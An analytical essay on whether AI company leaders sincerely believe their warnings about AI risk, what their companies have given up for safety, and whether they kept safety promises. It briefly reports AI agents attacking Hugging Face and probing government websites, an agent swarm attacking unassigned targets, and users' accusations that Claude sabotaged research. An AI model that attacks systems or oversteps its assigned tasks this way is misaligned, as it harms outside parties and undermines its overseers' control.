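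Coxon also gave the most direct testimony about what leaders believe. In posts quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers phrase things in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear privately. If he is right, they have been playing down the danger in public. He was accusing their companies of recklessness, so he had no obvious reason to flatter them. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he criticized OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared the pressure would lead it to do so.

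Two current employees backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which is the opposite of what one would expect if the warnings were insincere.

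In reply, an Anthropic spokesperson told City AM that the company had some of the industry's strongest safeguards and had always been open about "unprecedented risks" (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). Amodei went further, saying "I agree with Jacob [Coxon] much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*), but he continued to build AI. His agreement is good evidence that he shares Coxon's fears, but it is no evidence that he would act on them as Coxon did.

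Anthropic began with a similar departure from OpenAI, as Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman recall in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. In May 2024, several prominent insiders quit OpenAI and accused it of abandoning its principles, six months after its staff had threatened to leave if Altman did not return (Goldman, 2024). Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He now works at Anthropic, so he has a stake in the comparison, although he made the accusation as he was leaving OpenAI. Anthropic has lost people too, including Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher who left in February 2026 with a letter warning that the world was in danger.

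### Agreements not to criticize

For years outsiders could not tell how much former employees were holding back. Alexander writes that when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticize the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. In May of that year, journalists revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to make this promise for life and threatening to take back equity they had already earned. The agreements also barred people from mentioning that they had signed. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat, and OpenAI released most former employees from their promises.

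Anthropic had also routinely put such clauses in its severance agreements, as co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024. He said the company had never tied them to earned equity, was removing them, and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. OpenAI's version was much harsher because it put people's savings at risk. But both companies had been asking departing staff to keep quiet while presenting themselves as unusually open about danger. The silence of former staff before mid-2024 is therefore unreliable evidence that they were content.

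### Sam Altman's candor

OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 over complaints that he was not "consistently candid" with it, Parmy Olson (2026) writes in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*. Earlier that year he had told an interviewer, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." When it did, he joined investors and more than 700 employees in a campaign against the decision and was back in less than five days. The law firm WilmerHale then investigated. According to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*, the inquiry ended without clear findings on his integrity, and the public never got a written report.

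In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of memos by OpenAI staff, including Amodei and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever, as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Sutskever had compiled about seventy pages of messages and personnel documents for the board. Techzine reports that he accused Altman of offering the same job to two people and lying about safety protocols, and that Amodei wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

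Many of the article's sources were anonymous, as the NonZero Newsletter noted, but several people repeated its main charge under oath a month later, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Helen Toner, a former board member, described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever confirmed that he had written of a "consistent pattern of lying". He said he later supported Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed, so his support did not mean he had withdrawn the charge. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

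Amodei, Sutskever and Murati all went on to run competing companies, so their accounts call for some caution. But Sutskever wrote his memo while he was still at OpenAI, and Toner has no rival laboratory to promote.

Altman denies the charge. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes him in court calling himself "an honest and trustworthy business person" and saying there had been misunderstandings. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said. He had been more contrite in April, in a blog post after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reports that he called himself "a flawed person", apologized to people he had hurt and admitted handling the conflict with the board badly. He blamed being conflict-averse. That could explain some of what Murati described, since someone who hates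 conflict may tell people what they want to hear, but it would not make his assurances more reliable.

The witnesses accused Altman of misleading colleagues and directors, which makes his public statements harder to use as evidence of what he believes. The accusations don't show that he thinks AI is safe, because a person can mislead colleagues while being frightened of AI. In 2023 he signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and later that year he said he did not think humanity would go extinct. He may have changed his mind or been stressing different parts of the same view. In *What's Going on With OpenAI's Messaging?* (2024), Ozzie Gooen accused OpenAI of telling the public, regulators and investors incompatible things, but commenters rightly complained that he gave no citations.

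In a private email in October 2022, Altman told the board he wanted to release a small open model soon, partly because this would make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Outsiders would probably have seen the release as generous. The email came to light in the Musk case, and Willison reproduces it.

### Amodei, Musk and Hassabis

Amodei's private conduct at OpenAI seems to have matched what he said in public. Alexander, drawing on the *New Yorker*, writes that in 2017 Amodei hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avert an arms race. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, reportedly kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. Amodei is also willing to make awkward admissions. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) highlights one about Anthropic's long risk reports: "we are still the ones choosing what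 to include and omit".

He has still changed his position in ways that suited his company. He dismissed the pause proposed in a 2023 open letter as premature, and publicly supported slowing down only in September 2026, when Anthropic was at or near the front. He says he changed his mind because AI systems now help to build their successors and because a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody gave them. Both developments are real, but an outsider cannot tell whether they would have persuaded him as readily if Anthropic had been far behind.

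Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade. He signed the 2023 letter and started xAI the same year. When Amodei published his essay on pacing, Musk replied, "Dario is right." Grech (2026) observes in *Dario Is Right* that this reply required no sacrifice from him. At the trial, Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's safety mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and pass that control to his children, though Altman had his own interests at stake. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety.

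There is less evidence about Hassabis. He signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and the Washington Free Beacon's hostile editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) counted Google DeepMind among the companies that joined Amodei's call for a slower pace. He has not faced anything like Altman's cross-examination, so his cleaner reputation may be due to better conduct or just to less scrutiny.

Amodei almost certainly believes that AI could be catastrophic, since he acted on that belief when doing so brought him no money. Hassabis probably believes it too, though there is less evidence. Musk's fear is probably real as well, but his actions seem to reflect at least as much fear of other people controlling AI. Altman very likely believed his warning in 2015. Since then, many people who worked closely with him have said that he tells people what they want to hear, so neither his warnings nor his reassurances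 are good evidence of what he believes.

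## What have the companies given up for safety?

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued that Anthropic was not behaving like a company afraid of its own technology, and listed nine things it had done over the past year as evidence. He was unhappy with the company's response to criticism of a bill it had drafted. Amodei answered on X with nine decisions from the same year that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer.

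### Two lists about one company

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces Calvin's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Four items are about speed. Anthropic has its own chip design team, has deals for $500 billion of computing power, and spends heavily on using AI to accelerate AI research, and Claude now "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI development tasks. Two are about rules. Anthropic changed its scaling policy, and it has a second, weaker framework that places no binding requirements on models used inside the company. Three are about what Anthropic has told the government and the public. It wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a "misconfiguration", and later walked this back. It said that "you can't do safety from second place". Its draft bill would have displaced much of state law.

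Amodei replied that the four items about speed were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. He defended the rule changes as necessary flexibility. The last three, he conceded, could have been handled better, and he took responsibility for them. His own list was:

- helping to pass SB 53, California's AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular
- strict biological safeguards
- delaying general access to its Mythos-class models
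- publishing a policy essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*
- its dispute with the Pentagon
- supporting controls on chip exports
- refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies
- publishing long reports on its models and their risks
- contributing 5 percent of stock to a public benefit fund

Some of these are weak evidence. A company gives up almost nothing by writing an essay. Export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so a company that cared only about profit might support them too. Mowshowitz still gives Anthropic credit for continuing to support them as OpenAI stopped. The stock contribution is probably worth a great deal, but it is better evidence of generosity than of caution, because giving away shares does not slow or restrict any model.

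The ban on Chinese-controlled customers is stronger evidence. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies that are more than half owned by Chinese firms, even if they operate outside China. Amodei later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. Part of the motive may have been commercial, because a customer can use Claude's answers to train a competing model, but most companies would deal with that more cheaply.

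Amodei claims that his list far outweighs Calvin's. It's hard to see how anyone could check this, since each man picked the examples that suited him and there is no common unit for comparing a delayed model with a misleading letter. It is more useful to look closely at the biggest sacrifices.

### Holding back Mythos

Mythos-class models are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic had them in February 2026 but did not release them to the public until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). In between, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. Anthropic announced the program in April as Project Glasswing, with Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft among the partners. It was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

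Amodei wrote that the delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is plausible if a lead means having a better product on sale than anyone else, but less plausible if it means being ahead in research, because a company's own researchers can still use a model it withholds from customers. The delay also did not leave Anthropic short of money. Most of the second quarter fell within the delay, and Anthropic's revenue for that quarter was still more than $11.5 billion, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Anthropic might have earned considerably more with Mythos on general sale, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

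No law required Anthropic to delay Mythos. But a company short of chips may have to ration a large new model anyway, and any company would hesitate to sell a tool that could break into its customers' banks. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot by doing the things on Amodei's list, but thinks that other legitimate considerations forced it to do several of them, in ways the public could not see. A purely commercial company would probably have delayed Mythos for some time, but whether it would have waited four months depends on private facts about Anthropic's chips and its lawyers' advice.

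The benefit to safety is easier to see. By October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. So the near match from China came about eight months after the first Mythos-class model, and for half of that time Anthropic kept its own model away from most potential attackers. Anthropic also can't recover whatever it lost in the spring by delaying, even if it changes its policy now.

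### Safeguards that also stop biologists

Biological safeguards are an ongoing expense. They typically include classifiers, separate models that check users' requests and the main model's answers and block anything that looks like help with a weapon. But a vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask the same question about a virus.

This is worse because terrorists are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 100,000 biology requests is malicious, and that the filter catches 95 percent of malicious requests while wrongly blocking 1 percent of innocent ones. It would block about 1,000 innocent requests for every malicious one it stopped. A company can reduce that number by loosening the filter, but more dangerous requests would then get through.

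Anthropic has chosen strict safeguards on biology. Constantin reports that Amodei said biologists joke about them and competitors sometimes use them as a selling point against Claude. He justified them by citing worrying results in trials of how much the models help people with biology, and said the company had detected and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons.

Anthropic's biology filter is easy to verify, because any biologist with a subscription can see what Claude refuses to discuss. It is also fairly good evidence that the company isn't acting only for profit. Every AI company has some reason to avoid being linked to an epidemic, but if competitors win customers by being less strict, commercial pressure favors a looser filter than Anthropic's. The evidence is weaker because Anthropic can loosen the filter whenever it likes. Biologists are also a small part of its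 market, so it may lose little revenue even if the filter annoys them considerably.

A more recent restriction is harder to interpret. In late November some users accused Claude of sabotaging their machine learning research, and one of them, Pietro Schirano, built a tool to send such work to other companies' models. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research when the model is in use, but that while training Claude Fable 5.2 it had limited some AI research skills, such as writing the low-level code that runs calculations on chips (Pearl, *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, 2026). Anthropic presumably loses some customers this way. But its competitors are among those who most want a model that is good at AI research, so a company that merely wanted to stay ahead might impose the same limit. The restriction would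 be more convincing as a sacrifice if Anthropic accepted an equal limit on its own research.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic was willing to support a wide range of military work but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement.

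The department threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, a term normally used for suppliers, usually foreign ones, that could endanger national security. Anthropic still refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department went ahead and applied the label, which put pressure on military contractors to drop Claude as well.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours. Altman said it contained the same two principles, and he urged the department to offer the same terms to every AI company, including Anthropic. But OpenAI had accepted the language about lawful purposes that Anthropic had rejected, so its protections depended more on what the law forbade. After an outcry, OpenAI added more explicit wording on domestic surveillance, and Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked opportunistic.

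Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction later that month, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a different law, so part of the penalty remained in place.

This is the most persuasive item on Amodei's list. Anthropic knew about the threat when it refused, and all the pressure was to give in. The public doesn't have to take the company's word for the penalty, because a hostile government imposed it openly. The refusal also brought a burst of favorable publicity and new users to Claude, but few executives would have picked a fight with the president and the military to get them.

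Anthropic showed that it would lose business and powerful friends rather than permit two particular uses of its models. But it did not have to slow the development of those models, a step that its leaders' warnings about loss of control would seem to require.

The episode reflects worse on OpenAI, but accepting the contract doesn't prove it was insincere. A company could honestly believe it would do more good by negotiating from inside, and Altman did speak up for the competitor OpenAI was displacing. An insincere company, though, would also have taken the contract and said much the same things.

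### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has twice stopped training some of its best models, which Anthropic had not done when Amodei wrote his list. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. On August 7, the company concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own safety framework. It announced a response on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

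OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Anthropic had already delayed the release of Mythos over similar concerns, but only after it had finished training the model.

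The second pause began on September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again (KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). It resumed four weeks later, with tighter security and no internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

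These pauses followed embarrassing incidents, when lawmakers were already pressing the companies to slow down. Any company would have had to respond after its software attacked another company. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence of good values than a voluntary delay would be, although a more reckless company might have fixed the specific hole and continued training.

It is uncertain how much OpenAI gave up. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes expert estimates that investigating the Hugging Face attack used $4 million to $15 million of computing power. Even the higher figure is less than 0.25 percent of OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion. Lost research time surely mattered more. The new monitoring may be the largest expense, because OpenAI says it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Staff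 are also expected to stop an activity if it sets off a serious alarm and they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. 刘 reports that Chinese readers called the process close to a black box, and that one wondered whether "paused for safety" would become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly. OpenAI was under commercial pressure at the time. Its quarterly operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and investors were disappointed that it was growing more slowly than Anthropic. That pressure made a real pause a bigger sacrifice, but it also gave OpenAI more reason to use safety as an excuse for a disappointing model, so it is weak evidence either way. Such an excuse is less likely for the second pause, because the government website incidents had given OpenAI a real problem to fix.

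### Google DeepMind

There is less evidence about Google. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but kept it from general release, partly because errors could damage the company's reputation. It released a rival to ChatGPT within months. Google was therefore cautious when it had little to lose by waiting, but became much less cautious once it had a serious competitor.

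Some delays between announcing a model and releasing it have nothing to do with safety. Google announced a model called Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026 without letting the public use it. In *AI #192* (2026), Mowshowitz attributes this to Google being bad at marketing. A delay for that reason deserves no credit for safety, just as a delay caused by a chip shortage at Anthropic would deserve none. Google may have cancelled or restricted other projects without telling anyone, and its profitable search business gives it less need to advertise its sacrifices to investors or recruits. But the public evidence shows no clear equivalent at Google to Anthropic's refusals or OpenAI's pauses.

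### Offers to slow down

Amodei's essay of September 12 went beyond individual products. He dismissed the 2023 pause because, in his view, models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026, he wrote, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training.

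OpenAI, Google and Musk supported a possible pause at the time, but they gave up little by doing so, because a company that endorses a pause everyone must join doesn't have to stop until everyone joins. OpenAI did pause later that month, but because of its own incidents.

On November 30, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines five principles for legislation, including a "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days in which developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. He wrote that Anthropic would unilaterally try a 14-day version, and that it had already delayed pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Eadicicco, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), reported that the company was also pausing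 general releases of new advanced models.

| Proposal | Who is bound now | What the rest depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Rivals choosing to match it, or a law |
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Anthropic | Anthropic's own judgment in January |
| Wait before a new model helps build its successors | Anthropic, for 14 days, as an experiment | A law requiring 60 to 90 days of everyone |
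| Shared limits for developers in democracies | Nobody | Rivals, and government help with legal obstacles |
| Coordination with China | Nobody | Governments |
| OpenAI's proposed limits on capability | Nobody | Agreement among rivals |

Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce, and a joint slowdown could look very much like such an agreement. So it is reasonable for Amodei to say he needs the government for some of this. It is also convenient, because a company risks less by supporting a strict rule while the rule is unlikely to pass.

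The six-week delay is the best test of how much Anthropic will do alone. Amodei called it "very substantial" because the top American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If everything else stops for those six weeks, the delay gives up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China.

Researchers can keep improving existing models and preparing the next run during the delay. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. He expected the 14-day wait to slow progress more. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research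 would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A 60-to-90-day rule would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures come from a speculative model with wide uncertainty, but even if they are wrong, the comparison suggests that delaying one stage of training postpones dangerous capabilities by much less than the length of the delay.

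Investors do not seem to have been alarmed. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, which had been listed for 11 days, rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, and investors may have liked the company's reputation for care. Still, shares would not normally rise on news of a large sacrifice of future profits. OpenAI's four-week stoppage that autumn had also made it safer for Anthropic to slow down.

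A commenter on the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the pause might be a normal gap between training runs presented as a safety measure. Another replied that a fake pause would be an egregious deception and that somebody inside the company would expose it. Many Anthropic employees are openly worried about AI, so that is a fair argument against an outright lie, but it is weaker against an exaggeration because staff may disagree about when the run would have started.

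Outside evidence on Anthropic's overall speed is less flattering. The company let METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, review its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted this finding with Amodei's calls to slow down. The finding came before the six-week delay, so it doesn't show that the delay was meaningless, but it does show how much Anthropic had sped up by the time it decided to delay.

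Critics disagree about how much more Anthropic should do. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that anyone who builds superintelligence because others would do it worse has an even greater duty to change those circumstances. He complains that Amodei changed the subject when a television interviewer asked whether AI could kill all humans. In his two essays, Amodei at least tries to change the circumstances, but a leader who badly wanted a law would presumably answer that question plainly.

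From the opposite side, Albergotti (2026) argued in his headline that *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*. The argument has some merit, since the race costs billions and every company would save money if they all slowed down together. But that motive explains a joint slowdown much better than it explains a delay that Anthropic took on alone.

Amodei argues against going further alone because a race to the top works best from the front, though he concedes in a footnote to the sequel that it still works to some extent from behind. His account of how the race works suggests why. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. A company in second place could do that too. Mowshowitz makes the same point in *On Dario’s Second Pacing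 the Frontier Essay* (2026), and adds that Anthropic's strategy draws rivals into a faster race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. He also worries that recruits will name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. If a company in second place can still influence the others, Anthropic could give up more of its lead than it has and keep some influence.

### A ceiling on capability

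OpenAI made its own offer on the same day as Amodei's sequel. Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. It is striking that OpenAI's leaders put this in writing, but it doesn't bind them until developers agree on numerical limits.

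They suggested using perplexity for the numbers. It measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. If that probability rises to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. The measure is simple and developers already use it.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most serious, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a ceiling on prediction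 would not prevent those gains. OpenAI itself stopped this kind of training in August and again in September because of safety concerns.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have an interest in which measure the industry adopts. But publishing figures that a competitor asked for is a small concession that the public can see. Comparing models' perplexity with what they can do would test the objection.

### How much the companies spend

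The simplest measure of priorities would be the share of staff, computing power and money that each company devotes to safety. None of the three leading companies appears to publish all of these in a form that outsiders can compare. Amodei says Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing risks and informing the public about them. OpenAI's 20 percent for monitoring is more specific, but it is a share of the computing power being monitored, not of all the computing power the company uses.

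It is hard to measure what the companies have given up for safety, partly because some safety work also benefits them commercially. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and also makes it a better product. Securing a model's trained parameters against theft protects the public from misuse, but it also protects the company's most valuable property. A company could double its reported safety budget by reclassifying such work, without changing what its staff do. It would be more informative to know how much a company spends on work with no commercial use, such as looking for dangerous behavior that customers would never notice, and how often that work led it to change or stop a model.

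## Have the companies kept their safety promises?

A company that lists its sacrifices can leave out the ones it declined to make. Promises are harder to report selectively, because the company said in advance what it would do. An outsider can compare the exact wording and date of a promise with what the company then did, and consider its explanation for any difference. The company may have kept the promise, broken it, or openly withdrawn it before it came due. Some promises are too vague to judge this way.

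### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Nine more signed later. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights (the trained parameters) from theft and report publicly on what their models could do.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 companies on each. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 percent of them, and the whole team discussed the rest.

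OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. The average was 53 percent, and Apple came last with 13. The weakest area was the security of model weights, on which 11 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average there as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but only 17 percent fits the scores they report for individual companies. The next weakest area, at 34 percent, was paying outsiders to report flaws. Watermarking scored high, at 92 percent, partly because companies that made no images or audio automatically got full marks.

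A company could score zero in this study without having broken its word. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company with excellent but secret security would get no credit for it. The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even if the company was also doing something that contradicted them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI's 83 percent therefore measures the compliance it had documented, which may differ from what it had achieved. And some of the commitments, such as "advancing AI safety research", are so vague that they would be hard to break.

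### The Seoul commitments and a late report from Google

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published frameworks when they signed, so they kept the promise without doing anything more. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs shortly before the deadline. xAI had only a draft ready, promised a final version within three months and took about six. Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, missed the deadline, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was still urging both to publish a full framework.

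The companies also made a harder promise in Seoul, that in the extreme they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds in their frameworks. But each company chooses its own thresholds and could set them so high that no model would ever cross them.

The following spring, Google faced a dispute over whether it had kept its 2023 promise to the White House to publish reports on all significant new public releases. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and within days offered it free to everyone. It did not publish a model card, the usual summary of a model's abilities and safety tests, until April 16, and critics found the six-page document thin. Google said that the March release was experimental and that it had tested the model beforehand. In August, 60 British lawmakers also accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

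On an ordinary reading, Google broke its White House promise for three weeks and then kept it poorly. Safety information is most useful when people start using a model, and a release labeled experimental is still public. Google can argue that it kept to the wording, since neither set of commitments gives a deadline for safety reports. The charge that it broke its Seoul commitments is weaker, because those ask for transparency only in general terms and let companies withhold sensitive commercial information. OpenAI had a similar lapse that April, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model. Both episodes came too late to affect Wang and colleagues' scores.

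### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later both leaders had left and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never got close to that share. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Most of the sources said this got worse after the board's failed attempt to fire Altman, but one said the team had been short of computing power from the start. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

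OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. In a letter to US senators that summer, it said that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company and that it was still honoring it. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI dedicated the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence and said it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also called the new team its main research bet, so refusing that team's requests is hard to reconcile with the pledge.

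OpenAI also never explained how it would calculate the 20 percent. One of Kahn's sources said the team did not know whether to expect 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or almost nothing until the fourth. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim to have kept its word. Doing so would by then take only a small share of its computing power, because the pledge covers only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its computing power has grown twentyfold since then (an invented figure), 20 percent of the old total is 1 percent of the new one. OpenAI broke the promise as the team understood it. Outsiders cannot check whether it is keeping the promise as literally worded, because OpenAI has published neither the total nor an account of how much computing power it has used toward the pledge.

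### Anthropic's pause pledge

The best-known safety promise in the industry was Anthropic's pledge to pause training or releasing models if adequate safeguards were missing. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was the first safety framework of its kind when Anthropic published it in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic said that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their growth outran its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

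Anthropic broke some of the smaller rules in the first year, and outsiders know this because Anthropic reported it. It finished one round of tests three days late, ran some tests without basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, and did not design one set of tests to establish the safety margin it had promised. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then relaxed some of the rules it had broken, for example by allowing six months between tests instead of three.

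In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it developed models at the level below. On May 14 it decided that its next security standard, ASL-3, need not protect against sophisticated insiders, and it put the standard into effect later that month. It argued that only a few employees could steal a model and that the standard was mainly about large numbers of outsiders getting around the safeguards. That may well be right, but a company can avoid failing any standard that it is free to rewrite shortly before the standard applies.

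The biggest change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) came in February 2026 with version 3.0. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund compare it with earlier versions and note that Anthropic had always allowed itself an exception. The later wording is in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still current in December.

| Version | When Anthropic would stop or delay | What rivals could change |
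|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | If its models outran its safety procedures | It might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | If it lacked safeguards that kept the risk of catastrophe acceptable | It might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
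| 3.0 (February 2026) | If it had a clear lead, or if all its close rivals had strong safeguards | It makes no promise to delay if a close rival is careless |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same, and it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases | The same |

Anthropic's old policy set strict safeguards by default and let the company lower them if rivals were careless. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and promises stricter ones only if its rivals have them too or it is well ahead. Anthropic kept its existing protections, but it no longer commits to defenses strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves and instead recommends them for the whole industry.

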